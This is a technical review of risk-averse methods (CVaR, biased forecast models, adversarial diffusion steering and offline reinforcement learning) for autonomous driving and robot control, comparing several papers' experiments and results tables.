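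The forecast stays readable, but the modified cost is harder to interpret because it no longer measures only the harm done. Rare outcomes also remain rare in the planner's samples, although over-sampling them with corrected weights could help, as it does in training.

Return capping applies the same formula to the total cost of a run. Minimising the average excess over t is equivalent to minimising the average of max(C, t), so reducing the cost of a run that is already below t does not improve the objective. The method divides this capped total among the steps, which lets every run contribute to training. It needs the right threshold, but that depends on the best policy, which is not known in advance.

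*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) applies the formula to diffusion models, which generate an image from random noise by removing the noise in small steps. The method leaves the pretrained model unchanged and steers the steps towards outputs with a low cost. The objective combines expected cost and CVaR, with a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Once the threshold is fixed, existing risk-neutral steering methods can minimise this objective by using the modified cost.

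For a given threshold, the best output distribution is an exponential tilt of the pretrained one towards low modified costs. The tilt is towards low costs because the diffusion model acts as the policy, and the engineer wants to improve its outputs. A biased predictor tilts towards high costs because it represents the world, which the planner cannot control.

Finding the threshold t takes care because the best achievable value can have several local minima as t changes. Liang and Yu remove these minima by adding a quadratic term, which introduces a small error. They then use a search that discards a third of the remaining interval at each step.

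The experiments tested the method on artificial data with many extreme values and on images of cats from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In the image test below, the cost measures how poorly an image compresses. CVaR is the average cost over the worst 20% of images, and lower values are better in every column.

| Method | Artificial data, mean | Artificial data, CVaR | Images, mean | Images, CVaR |
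|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.37 | 8.38 | 96.0 | 123.4 |
| Risk-neutral steering | 0.71 | 1.34 | 73.0 | 89.7 |
| CVaR steering | 0.59 | 1.02 | 67.1 | 78.4 |

In a further test with a score for visual appeal, CVaR steering raised the average of the worst 20% only from 5.52 to 5.53.

CVaR steering also improved the mean in these tests, which Liang and Yu say the method does not guarantee. Part of the improvement may come from stronger steering. At the 20% level, the modified cost counts every unit above the threshold five times, while the penalty for leaving the pretrained model stays the same. Liang and Yu repeated the comparison on the artificial data at four penalty strengths. CVaR steering produced fewer high-cost outputs at all four, and its outputs remained more typical of the pretrained model for a given reduction in high costs.

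## Driving simulations that compare the two approaches

Nishimura and colleagues compared a biased predictor, which the experiments on policy training did not include, with a planner that minimises CVaR. They tested both on a simulated street with a single pedestrian. Both systems used the same base predictor, cost function and risk level, so the test comes close to isolating the effect of putting the caution in the predictions rather than in the planner.

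### How the predictor learns its bias

The base predictor, which decodes random latent vectors into possible paths, is a type of network called a conditional variational autoencoder. Nishimura and colleagues trained it to reproduce the paths in their data and then froze it. To add the bias, they trained a second encoder, a network that sets the distribution of the latent vectors. Its inputs are the pedestrian's past path, the car's planned path and the risk level. Each training step has four parts:

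1. Draw latent vectors from the original distribution, decode them, and calculate what each predicted path would cost the car.
2. Estimate CVaR from those costs.
3. Draw latent vectors from the new encoder's distribution, decode them with the frozen decoder, and average their costs.
4. Adjust the new encoder so that this average moves towards the CVaR estimate, with a penalty for moving far from the original distribution.

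The risk level varies at random during training, so one network covers the whole range from average cost to nearly the worst cost. The penalty for missing the target grows in proportion to the size of an underestimate, but only logarithmically once an overestimate passes a threshold. (The published formula drops from 1 to 0 at that threshold. Adding 1 to the logarithm would close the gap, so this may be a misprint.)

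The simulated street has equal numbers of slow and fast pedestrians. In the scene Nishimura and colleagues illustrate, the car would hit a slow one. When they set the risk level to the worst 5%, the biased predictor produced mostly slow pedestrians and rarely fast ones. The latent vector had only two dimensions, so they could plot the distribution the new encoder had learned. As the risk level rose, the centre of the distribution moved towards latent vectors that decode into high-cost paths, and its spread shrank.

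The training target is itself estimated from samples, at most 256 at a time for road traffic. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is absent from 77% of batches of 256, so most of the targets would not reflect it. There is time to draw many more samples during training than in a moving car, but this does not remove the problem of rare events.

### Slower pedestrians and fewer samples

In the planning test, the car drove along a straight road and could change only its speed. The planner minimised the sum of the estimated risk from the pedestrian and a penalty for departing from a steady 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h). It searched for a trajectory using the cross-entropy method. It sampled 100 candidates, averaged the best 30, sampled another 100 around that average, and continued for ten rounds.

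The planner drew forecasts for its initial plan and reused them for all 1,000 candidates. This probably causes little error in the bias here, because the search changes only the car's speed and stays fairly close to the initial plan. Candidates as different as plans A and C would be a harder test.

The risk term uses a cost based on time to collision. At each moment the cost is

exp(−t²/(2λ₁) − d²/(2λ₂))

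where t is the time until the car and the pedestrian would be closest if both kept their present velocity, and d is the distance between them at that point. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how quickly the cost falls with time and distance. If the two are already moving apart, t is 0 and d is their present distance. The cost of an episode is the average over its time steps. It approaches 1 when a collision is imminent throughout and 0 when there is no danger, so it measures how close the car came to trouble and not how often it hit someone.

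Nishimura and colleagues then made the pedestrians 25% slower than in training, without retraining the predictor. They ran 500 episodes for each combination and set the risk level to the worst 5% for both cautious systems.

| Predictor | Forecast samples | Planner minimises | Pedestrians | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 64 | Expected cost | As in training | 0.23 ± 0.01 |
| Unbiased | 64 | Expected cost | 25% slower | 0.44 ± 0.02 |
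| Unbiased | 64 | CVaR | 25% slower | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| Biased | 64 | Expected cost | 25% slower | 0.34 ± 0.02 |
| Unbiased | 1 | CVaR | 25% slower | 0.46 ± 0.02 |
| Biased | 1 | Expected cost | 25% slower | 0.34 ± 0.02 |

With 64 samples, the biased predictor's advantage over the CVaR planner is 0.03. If the ± values are 95% confidence intervals, as in the paper's graphs, chance could just barely produce this difference. With one sample, the advantage is 0.12, which is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

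With one sample, the CVaR planner is no more cautious than a risk-neutral one. Its cost is 0.46, close to the risk-neutral planner's 0.44 with 64 samples. The biased predictor has already shifted its forecasts towards slow pedestrians, so even one sample usually shows the danger.

The main benefit of the biased predictor is therefore that it needs fewer samples. In a separate test with pedestrians at their normal speeds, the CVaR planner had significantly higher costs when it used fewer than 16 samples, while the biased predictor had low costs at every sample size. Planning time grows in proportion to the number of samples. With 64 samples, the search evaluates the cost function 64,000 times, compared with 1,000 for one sample.

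The threshold of 16 samples depends on the scene. Half the simulated pedestrians are slow, so 16 samples almost always include a slow one. If only 5% were slow, as in the example with plans A and B, a planner with an unbiased predictor would need many more samples, and the saving from a biased predictor could be larger. The simulation did not test this case.

How much the experiment shows about distribution shift is less clear. Slower pedestrians raised the risk-neutral planner's cost by 0.21. The CVaR planner with 64 samples avoided about a third of that increase, and the biased predictor about half. But a cautious car keeps a greater distance from pedestrians at any walking speed, so some of the difference would exist without a shift. Separating the two effects requires comparing how much each system's cost rises when the pedestrians slow down, but the results for slower pedestrians include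 a matching figure at normal speed only for the risk-neutral planner.

The shift also makes an existing danger worse, because slow pedestrians were already the dangerous ones in scenes like the one illustrated, and the biased predictor had learned to assign them a higher probability. A pedestrian who turned back halfway, which never happened in training, would be a different test of robustness.

The biased predictor's small advantage at 64 samples may come partly from extra caution. It tracked the desired speed slightly worse than the CVaR planner at the worst 20% and worst 5% levels, and it overestimated risk more often. A CVaR planner with a slightly stricter risk level might therefore reach the same collision-related cost, with the same loss of speed. Comparing the two at equal tracking cost would settle this, but Nishimura and colleagues compared them at equal risk levels.

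With few samples, the CVaR planner kept noticeably closer to the desired speed, but only because it underestimated the danger. In one episode with a single forecast, its car almost hit the pedestrian, while the car using the biased predictor slowed slightly and kept a greater distance.

The larger drawback of the biased predictor is its extra training, which for road traffic took about 17 times as long as training the base predictor. A company does this training once for each model and cost function, and then saves computation at every planning step in every car. The approach would be much less attractive to a research group that changes its cost function every week, because the group would have to repeat the training each time.

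### Steering forecasts towards a collision

A predictor can also be biased without a second round of training. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, Zhao and Soatto (2025) trained a diffusion model on about 160,000 scenes from nuPlan, a driving dataset with its own simulator. The model generates future paths for surrounding road users, and without steering it forecasts normal behaviour.

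Zhao and Soatto generate adversarial forecasts by steering the diffusion model's denoising while the car is driving. At each step, the method finds the road user whose predicted path comes closest to the car's candidate plan, then moves the forecast in the direction that reduces the average distance between the two. The diffusion model continues to pull the paths towards realistic movement. The result is roughly the normal forecast multiplied by a factor that grows as the paths get closer to a collision. This factor resembles the exponential tilt used in the KL-closest forecast, with closeness in place of cost. However, the steering strength is fixed in advance and is not adjusted to make the expected cost equal a chosen risk measure.

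The planner then averages each candidate's cost over ten forecasts, two normal and eight adversarial. Zhao and Soatto call the method mixed adversarial diffusion predictions, or MAD. The method is plan-conditioned because each candidate has its own adversarial forecasts, and the planner remains risk-neutral. Zhao and Soatto built it on PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that proposes a fixed number of plans with different target speeds and positions in the lane.

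MAD needs more samples than the 2022 method. If the planner proposes 15 plans, it needs 120 steered forecasts for every decision, and each forecast takes several denoising steps with an extra gradient calculation. MAD avoids the second round of training and lets engineers change the steering immediately, but the car has to do more computation.

Zhao and Soatto tested MAD in simulated scenes because the standard nuPlan benchmark no longer separated good planners: every baseline scored between 91 and 92 out of 100. In the first set, a pedestrian at the roadside either runs or walks slowly across the road. The car has to slow down for the runner, but it should speed up slightly and pass before the slow walker. If it slowed down for the walker, it would reach the crossing point when the pedestrian is already in its lane, so too much caution can cause a collision. The second set adds other vehicles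 that drive normally, and in the third, a vehicle runs a red light.

The score, from 0 to 100, covers progress, comfort, time to collision and traffic rules. It falls to 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or makes too little progress. In the table below, the columns for the runner and the slow walker come from the scenes without other vehicles.

| Method | Overall | Runner | Slow walker | With other vehicles | Red light |
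|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-velocity forecast | 66.2 | 53.3 | 82.8 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| Expected cost | 79.5 | 59.2 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 83.5 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 79.2 | 87.2 |
| Worst case | 79.4 | 91.9 | 49.0 | 81.3 | 86.5 |
| No predicted collisions allowed | 81.6 | 74.4 | 92.8 | 82.4 | 78.7 |
| Up to 10% predicted collisions | 81.8 | 71.3 | 100.0 | 80.7 | 79.2 |
| MAD | 86.6 | 74.2 | 100.0 | 85.5 | 87.2 |

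MAD has the best overall score, 3.1 points above CVaR. Its advantage comes from the pedestrian scenes, as the two methods tie at the red light. The worst-case planner handles the runner far better than any other method, but it is too conservative with the slow walker, where it scores only 49 because it brakes when it should go. The scores come without confidence intervals, so it is hard to know how meaningful a gap of one or two points is.

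Zhao and Soatto also varied the share of adversarial forecasts in the scenes with a single pedestrian.

| Adversarial share | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.6 | 80.5 | 83.4 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 62.1 |

The planner scores much worse with only adversarial forecasts than with none, because it evaluates every candidate plan as if the pedestrian were heading for the vehicle. Making two of the ten forecasts normal raises the score from 62.1 to 87.1.

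The strength of the steering had little effect by comparison, with a score of 87.1 at half the chosen strength, at the chosen strength and at double. Zhao and Soatto suggest that the diffusion model keeps the forecasts realistic, and that the planner's cost function has an upper limit, so stronger steering may not raise a plan's cost any further. That limit may also explain the drop at 100%. If most candidate plans reach the maximum cost under the adversarial forecasts, the planner needs the normal forecasts to rank them.

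### Pure tail measures and blends

Zhao and Soatto attribute MAD's success to the weight it keeps on normal behaviour. They argue that risk measures can give this behaviour little or no weight and so make a car too cautious. This is true of CVaR, which ignores how a plan performs outside the worst cases.

Suppose a variant of plan B has a cost of 8 in the worst 10% of crossings and 2 in the rest. Its CVaR over the worst 10% is 8, the same as plan B's, although its cost is lower in the other 90%. A planner that minimises CVaR therefore ranks the two plans equally.

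But a risk measure can include ordinary cases too. One example adds 20% of the expected cost to 80% of CVaR. The variant then scores 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.9, compared with 8 for plan B, so the planner picks the variant. This blend is also a coherent risk measure. In its ambiguity set, every outcome keeps at least a fifth of its original probability, and none becomes more than 8.2 times as likely. MAD's average over normal and adversarial forecasts has the same form, except that it uses steered forecasts in place of the original forecast's tail. MAD's result is therefore evidence against pure tail measures, but it doesn't show how a blend would have performed on the same scenes.

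The evidence against pure tail measures is also incomplete, because Zhao and Soatto tested CVaR only at the worst 50%. If the baselines used ten samples, as MAD did, the CVaR planner averaged the five most costly ones. The worst-case planner used only the most costly sample, which with ten samples is the same as CVaR over the worst 10%. The untested levels in between would average two, three or four samples. From the CVaR planner to the worst-case planner, the score for the runner rises from 68.3 to 91.9 and the score for the slow walker falls from 100 to 49. An intermediate level might match MAD's 74.2 and 100.0, or the slow walker's score might start falling before the runner's has risen enough.

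Zhao and Soatto justify the middle setting by noting that CVaR behaves like expected cost at one extreme and like the worst case at the other. This doesn't show which setting gives the best compromise. They varied MAD's own setting in five steps, and the comparison would have been fairer if they had done the same for CVaR.

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* suggests that the level matters. It compares six planners over 500 episodes in simulated tasks that do not involve driving. In a task where the route to the goal passes through danger, the CVaR planner was too cautious to reach the goal often. The paper attributes this to the chosen level, not the planner, and reports that at intermediate levels the planner collides more but also reaches the goal more often. Another task shows why some caution is needed. Entering a dangerous area earns 10 points with probability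 90% and loses 90 points otherwise. The average is 0, so a planner that minimises expected cost has no reason to stay out.

The CVaR baseline also received only unbiased samples. Adversarial samples can reveal dangers that ten normal forecasts miss, so MAD's advantage could come from better samples, different weights, or both. The worst-case planner used unbiased samples too and scored 91.9 with the runner, so at least one of its forecasts usually showed a dangerous crossing in time. In these scenes, the problem for CVaR over the worst 50% was probably that the average gave the dangerous forecast too little weight, which a stricter level would have increased.

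### The comparison with the 2022 method

Zhao and Soatto excluded the biased predictor of Nishimura and colleagues from their experiments, along with other methods that learn from prepared collections of adversarial scenes. They write that the predictor trains on adversarial behaviour and may therefore fail on behaviour outside its training set.

In the 2022 paper, however, the base predictor learns from ordinary paths, which are random pedestrian movements in the simulator and recorded traffic in the road version. The second encoder learns from the base predictor's samples, using a cost function to identify high-cost ones. No step uses a collection of adversarial behaviour. Both methods bias a model of normal movement towards danger, the 2022 method by training the extra encoder and the other by calculating a gradient during driving.

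A narrower version of the objection does hold. The second encoder learns how to bias forecasts from the scenes, car trajectories and cost function used in its training, so it may set the wrong bias in an unfamiliar scene. MAD calculates its bias separately for each scene, so it does not depend on a network having learned the right one. It still depends on the diffusion model, which also learned from a limited set of scenes. If that model gives almost no probability to a pedestrian turning back, steering will rarely produce that forecast.

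Zhao and Soatto also doubt the 2022 method because it behaves like a risk-sensitive planner and could be too cautious. It behaves this way by design, since an exact bias for every candidate plan gives the same ranking as CVaR. On Zhao and Soatto's benchmark, it would probably score about the same as a CVaR planner with plenty of samples at the same risk level.

The score of 62.1 for adversarial forecasts alone does not measure the 2022 method. Those forecasts are steered towards a collision at a fixed strength, whereas the 2022 encoder biases its forecasts only until their average cost matches the chosen risk. At a mild risk level, most of its forecasts would still show normal behaviour.

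### Planners from 2026

In *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action*, a more recent paper on direct risk optimisation, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine a diffusion predictor with a planner that penalises the CVaR of safety violations. They measure a violation as the distance by which the car comes too close to another road user. They use ten forecasts and the worst 10%, so the tail is a single sample. The planner on the simulated street had trouble in this situation, but they argue that few samples are enough because vehicles have a limited number of plausible paths and the diffusion model already concentrates on the likely ones.

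The effect of the number of samples was tested on scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. Planned trajectories led to a collision in 1.09% of cases with five samples, 0.96% with ten and 1.30% with twenty. The car also followed its own plan step by step through 100 scenes while other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, and it completed 94 scenes with five samples, 96 with ten and 95 with twenty. A difference of one or two scenes is too small to mean much, so over this range the number of samples had little visible effect.

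This result conflicts with the earlier one less than it seems to. The test changes the risk level along with the sample size, because the planner rounds the tail up to a whole sample. It therefore uses the worst 20% of outcomes with five samples, but the worst 10% with ten or twenty. The planner also picks the worst sample separately at each of ten moments over the next five seconds. If one forecast is dangerous early and another late, it penalises both, although only one can happen. This makes it more cautious than a CVaR of the total cost would. Meng and colleagues also acknowledge that their predictor's trajectories lack diversity in some scenes. When forecasts are very similar, drawing more adds little information, and a danger that the predictor rarely produces is likely to be missing from twenty samples as well as ten.

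Their planner completed 96 of the 100 Waymo scenes, compared with 67 for the best baseline. On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, it completed 92, compared with 93 for the best baseline. The baselines differ from it in both predictor and planner. Meng and colleagues removed several components in turn to measure their effect, but did not replace CVaR with an average over the same ten samples, so how much the risk measure contributed remains unknown.

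*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* estimates clearance from a few samples and then corrects for the error. The method compares the estimated clearance of selected plans with the clearance that later occurred, and uses the differences to set a safety margin. It applies this correction after the planner has chosen, which matters because a planner tends to choose plans whose risk has been underestimated by chance. The margin covers errors in both forecasting and sampling. Margins of this type are reliable only while traffic resembles the data used to set them.

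Blends of average and tail cost have also appeared in driving. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, score each of 64 candidate trajectories under four possible future conditions. A network then predicts ten quantiles of the candidate's long-term outcome, where higher values are better. The average of all ten estimates the mean, and the average of the lowest two estimates CVaR over the worst 20%. The final score is

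(1 − λ) · mean + λ · CVaR − κ · standard deviation

where the standard deviation is taken across the four conditions and λ and κ are weights. With λ below 1, ordinary outcomes keep some influence, as Zhao and Soatto wanted, but the method achieves this with a risk measure in the planner. The last term is less well behaved, since it can lower a plan's score for doing unusually well under one condition.

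Predicting quantiles also reduces the need for samples, because the network learns the shape of the tail in training. Biasing the predictor serves the same purpose, but it produces a pessimistic forecast rather than an estimate of risk.

Zhao, Duan and colleagues replaced the scoring stage of an existing system, DrivoR, and kept its perception and way of generating candidates. The average score on HUGSIM, a simulator in which the car's actions affect what happens next, rose from 35.7 to 39.5. On the two versions of NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving plans, the scores rose from 93.1 to 94.2 and from 48.3 to 51.3. DrivoR gives each candidate a single score without simulating what would follow, so these gains combine the effects of looking further ahead and of using the risk measure.

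*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) combines a biased model with a tail measure during training. The researchers take a model that predicts how traffic will develop and train it to make one or two nearby vehicles obstruct the planner. They then freeze this adversary and train the planner against it. According to Nie and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training makes planners too conservative in normal traffic. It also optimises an average over attacks, which dilutes the rare failures that matter most. A tail measure addresses this second problem by giving the worst results more weight.

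For the first, they measure regret, which is how much worse the planner does than a fixed reference planner under the same attack. If an attack defeats both planners equally, regret is 0, so the planner has no incentive to become overcautious because of a collision it could not have avoided. A further constraint keeps the planner's general behaviour close to that of the reference planner.

Freezing the adversary makes training more stable, but it creates a problem like that of a fixed forecast. The adversary learned which manoeuvres hurt the reference planner, and a planner that has changed its behaviour may be vulnerable to others. Nie and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that holds while the new planner stays close to the reference planner. The constraint that keeps the two planners close to protect normal driving therefore also keeps the adversary relevant.

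## Biased dynamics models in learning from fixed datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy is learned entirely from records of past decisions, which is necessary when trying out actions would be dangerous or expensive. A hospital, for example, can't give patients random doses of a drug to find out which ones work, and it may have no reliable simulator of its patients. The data are a fixed set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Research in this area uses rewards instead of costs, so the worst cases here are those with the lowest total reward.

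### Why thin data mislead a policy

One approach is to use the records to learn a dynamics model, which gives a distribution over the next state for each state and action. An ordinary algorithm can then train a policy inside the model. But the model may be badly wrong about actions that rarely appear in the records. Training favours any action whose reward the model overestimates, a problem researchers call model exploitation.

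*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives a small example in which the state is a single number, the reward equals the state, and actions range from −1 to 1. The records contain only actions between −0.3 and 0.3, and the best of these is 0.3. A model fitted to the records predicts them well, but it also predicts, with no support from the records, that an action near 1 would lead to an even higher state. The policy trained in this model therefore picks an action near 1.

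The literature calls this problem distributional shift. In the earlier examples of distribution shift, such as the district with more slow pedestrians, conditions changed after training. Here the environment stays the same, and the policy's own choices take it away from the data.

Two kinds of uncertainty matter in this setting. Suppose a company has recorded 100,000 pedestrians crossing the road, and 5% of them walked slowly. The company knows the proportion well, but whether the next pedestrian will be slow is still a matter of chance. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more data would not reduce it. If the company has recorded only 20 pedestrians and one was slow, the proportion is also in doubt. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. An offline algorithm needs to avoid epistemic uncertainty even if its designer cares only about average reward. If the designer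 also wants to avoid rare bad outcomes, the algorithm needs to be cautious about aleatoric uncertainty too.

### How 1R2R biases its samples

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, proposed handling both kinds with a single risk measure. Their algorithm, 1R2R, works as follows:

1. Train seven neural networks on the records and keep the five that best predict transitions held back from training. Each network outputs a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
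2. Start from a recorded state and let the current policy choose an action.
3. Draw ten possible next states from the five networks taken together.
4. Rank the ten by their estimated value, which is the future reward expected from each, and reweight them according to the risk measure. For CVaR over the worst 50%, the five lowest get a probability of 20% each and the other five get 0.
5. Draw one next state from the reweighted ten, add the transition to a set of synthetic data, and continue for up to five steps.
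6. Update the policy and the value estimates with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using half recorded and half synthetic transitions. Then repeat from step 2.

The reweighting follows the risk-sensitive Bellman equation, so 1R2R targets dynamic risk. 1R2R is also a practical way to find the biased step-by-step model, because it learns the values and recalculates the bias from them during training. The five networks stay unbiased because the reweighting changes only which of their samples the policy learns from.

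The recorded transitions keep their natural frequencies, so 1R2R doesn't solve the equation exactly. For actions that are common in the records, the policy learns from a mixture of ordinary and pessimistic outcomes, somewhat like a blend of expected reward and CVaR. For actions missing from the records, it learns only from pessimistic ones. Rigter and colleagues included the recorded data because results were much worse without them. On one dataset for a simulated walking robot, leaving them out lowered the average score in the worst 10% of episodes from 46.0 to 1.8. The researchers think the recorded data help correct errors in the networks.

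### Why both kinds of uncertainty lower the value

Where data is scarce, the five networks tend to disagree, so the ten sampled states are widely spread. They are also widely spread where the networks all predict that the outcome depends on chance. In both cases the lowest-valued samples are well below the average, so the reweighting lowers the action's value.

Rigter and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Suppose each network predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_A, which represents chance. The centres of these distributions also vary normally from network to network, with standard deviation σ_E, which represents disagreement. A state drawn from a randomly chosen network then has variance σ_A² + σ_E². If the value changes by K for each unit of the state, the CVaR of the next state's value is

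CVaR_α = V(μ₀) − |K| · √(σ_A² + σ_E²) · φ(z_α)/α

Here V(μ₀) is the value at the average predicted state, φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and z_α is its α-quantile. The last factor is 0.80 for the worst 50% of cases and 1.75 for the worst 10%.

Because the variances add, the combined penalty is smaller than the sum of the separate penalties. With K = 1 and the worst 50%, a σ_A of 3 alone lowers the value by 2.4 and a σ_E of 4 alone lowers it by 3.2, for a sum of 5.6. Together they give a standard deviation of 5, which lowers the value by 4.0.

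In noisy environments, this weakens the protection against thin data. A σ_E of 5 lowers the value by 4.0 when σ_A is 0, but by only a further 0.8 when σ_A is 12, because the total standard deviation then rises only from 12 to 13. A designer could avoid this by applying separate risk measures to the two kinds of uncertainty, as Han and colleagues do with their inner and outer measures. Rigter and colleagues suggest this approach as future work, but it would add another setting to tune.

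### An adversarial model and two direct methods

*RAMBO-RL* (2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, biases the networks themselves. RAMBO trains the dynamics model to fit the records and, with a much smaller weight, to lower the value of the current policy. Where data are plentiful, the first aim dominates and the predictions stay accurate. Elsewhere, the model can become pessimistic without fitting the records much worse. In the example with actions between −1 and 1, RAMBO's model learned to predict low states for unrecorded actions, and the policy settled near 0.3.

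RAMBO looks for the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst plausible model and uses no risk measure, so it is averse to epistemic uncertainty but neutral towards chance. If the records clearly show that an action has a high average reward and an occasional disaster, RAMBO's objective gives no reason to avoid it.

ORAAC and CODAC optimise risk directly, without a dynamics model. Both learn the distribution of total future reward for each state and action, then train the policy to do well on a risk measure of that distribution. They need a separate method for staying close to the data. ORAAC, which Urpí, Curi and Krause introduced in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), constrains the policy to resemble the recorded behaviour. CODAC, by Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), lowers its estimates of future reward for actions outside the data.

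Rigter and colleagues consider 1R2R simpler, because one mechanism handles both problems and the algorithm doesn't have to learn a distribution of total reward. However, it has to train an ensemble of dynamics models, which ORAAC and CODAC do not.

### Results without randomness

The first tests used three simulated robots whose movements have no random element, with four datasets for each. The datasets came from a random policy, a partly trained "medium" policy, the whole training history of that policy (medium-replay), and a mixture of medium and expert behaviour (medium-expert). Scores run from about 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert.

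The goal here was a high average score, so risk aversion was useful only for avoiding actions the datasets do not cover. Averaged over the 12 datasets, RAMBO scored 68.9, 1R2R 67.8, CODAC 61.3 and ORAAC 24.5. Rigter and colleagues describe ORAAC and CODAC as performing poorly, but CODAC averaged only 6.5 points below 1R2R overall and scored slightly higher than it on the medium-expert datasets.

Without the reweighting, 1R2R's training diverged on three of the 12 datasets. The half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, did about as well without reweighting on three of its four datasets, so an ordinary policy does not always exploit the model's errors.

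### Results with randomness

For tasks with randomness, the goal was to achieve the best CVaR over the worst 10% of episodes. In the currency task, the policy has to exchange 100 units of one currency for another before a deadline, and the rate may improve or worsen while it waits. In the HIV task, the policy sets the doses of two drugs over 50 periods of 20 days, and the drugs' effectiveness varies at random.

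| Method | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R with one network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| 1R2R without reweighting | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| ORAAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 6.6 |

In the currency task, nearly all the benefit came from caution about chance outcomes. The version with one network had no disagreement between networks to guard against, yet it scored almost as well in the worst 10% as the full ensemble. RAMBO had a far higher average but did no better in the worst cases than 1R2R without reweighting. CODAC, which optimises risk directly, was slightly better than 1R2R in the worst 10% and slightly worse on average.

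In the HIV task, RAMBO nearly matched 1R2R on both measures without any aversion to chance, so avoiding unreliable predictions probably mattered most. Rigter also reports that in the worst 2% of episodes, 1R2R scored 43.7 and RAMBO 42.0. A risk-neutral policy trained through live trials in the simulator scored only 38.4 in its worst 2%, although its average was much higher. Rigter and colleagues suggest that ORAAC and CODAC did badly because it is hard to learn a whole distribution of rewards from a fixed and very noisy dataset.

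The third test added random pushes, like gusts of wind, to two of the robots. The table shows the score in the worst 10% of episodes, averaged over both robots and two strengths of wind. CQL and TD3+BC are risk-neutral methods that do not use a dynamics model.

| Method | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 31.2 | 42.9 | 36.6 |
| CODAC | 32.4 | 34.4 | 36.5 |
| ORAAC | 13.2 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
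| RAMBO | 25.5 | 36.2 | 25.6 |
| CQL | 36.8 | 31.5 | 58.9 |
| TD3+BC | 35.5 | 29.6 | 58.5 |

1R2R was within 10% of the best score on seven of the eight medium and medium-replay datasets, but on none of the medium-expert datasets, where the two risk-neutral methods did far better in the worst cases than any method designed for risk. Rigter and colleagues point to earlier findings that model-based methods have trouble with datasets that mix different kinds of behaviour.

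These robot tasks are a weak test of risk aversion. Rigter acknowledges that average and worst-case scores in them are strongly correlated, perhaps because the same policy is best for both. For example, a robot that rarely falls has a high average score and few bad episodes. The currency task separates the two goals, but he calls it a toy problem that does not represent real ones.

Rigter and colleagues also tried a risk measure that keeps some weight on every outcome, including the best. On the robot tasks with wind, its average score in the worst 10% of episodes was 33.5, compared with 36.9 for CVaR. They suggest that the best predicted outcomes sometimes come from errors in the model, so a policy that learns from them becomes too optimistic. Zhao and Soatto's driving planner did better when it kept some weight on normal behaviour, but ignoring the best outcomes has an extra benefit when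 the model is unreliable.

ORAAC's results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In every environment in its own paper, it had a better CVaR over the worst 10% than every method it was compared with. Those tasks include rare penalties for entering a risky region. Rigter and colleagues did not run 1R2R on them, and Rigter writes that the normal distributions 1R2R uses are unsuitable for such dynamics. For example, if a pedestrian passes either in front of a car or behind it, a single normal distribution may be centred on the car, where the pedestrian never is.

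### Choosing the level of caution

1R2R applies its risk measure at every step, but the tests score whole episodes. No formula converts a per-step risk level into a whole-episode one for these tasks, so Rigter and colleagues tried CVaR over the worst 50%, 70% and 90% of sampled next states and kept the level that scored best. For 15 of the 24 robot datasets this was 90%, which discards only the best of the ten samples. Such a mild level works best because the caution compounds over many steps, as it did for the delivery robot.

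The best level was found by running the trained policies in the real environment, which an offline method is supposed to avoid. Most of the competing methods were tuned in the same way, so the comparison is still reasonably fair. But a hospital could not tune its policy like this, so its results might be worse than those in the tables.

ORAAC and CODAC can take the worst 10% of episodes as their objective from the start. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) extends this direct approach to a wider class of static measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles of total reward and can give the worse ones more weight. It criticises model-based methods because they need a lot of computation and because a small error at each step can grow over a long simulation. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists compounding errors among the field's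 persistent challenges. 1R2R limits these errors by simulating at most five steps at a time. One training run took 16 to 24 hours on a desktop computer with a single graphics card.

### When the models agree and the danger remains

1R2R and many other offline methods use disagreement between models to identify unreliable predictions. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested whether disagreement also indicates danger. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in a 10-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it could detect only with a laser scanner. Its planner compared 50 ten-step action sequences, mainly by how close each would bring the robot to the goal. Wang kept the dynamics model and planner fixed and changed only an added risk term.

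| Risk term | Collisions at weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between models | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

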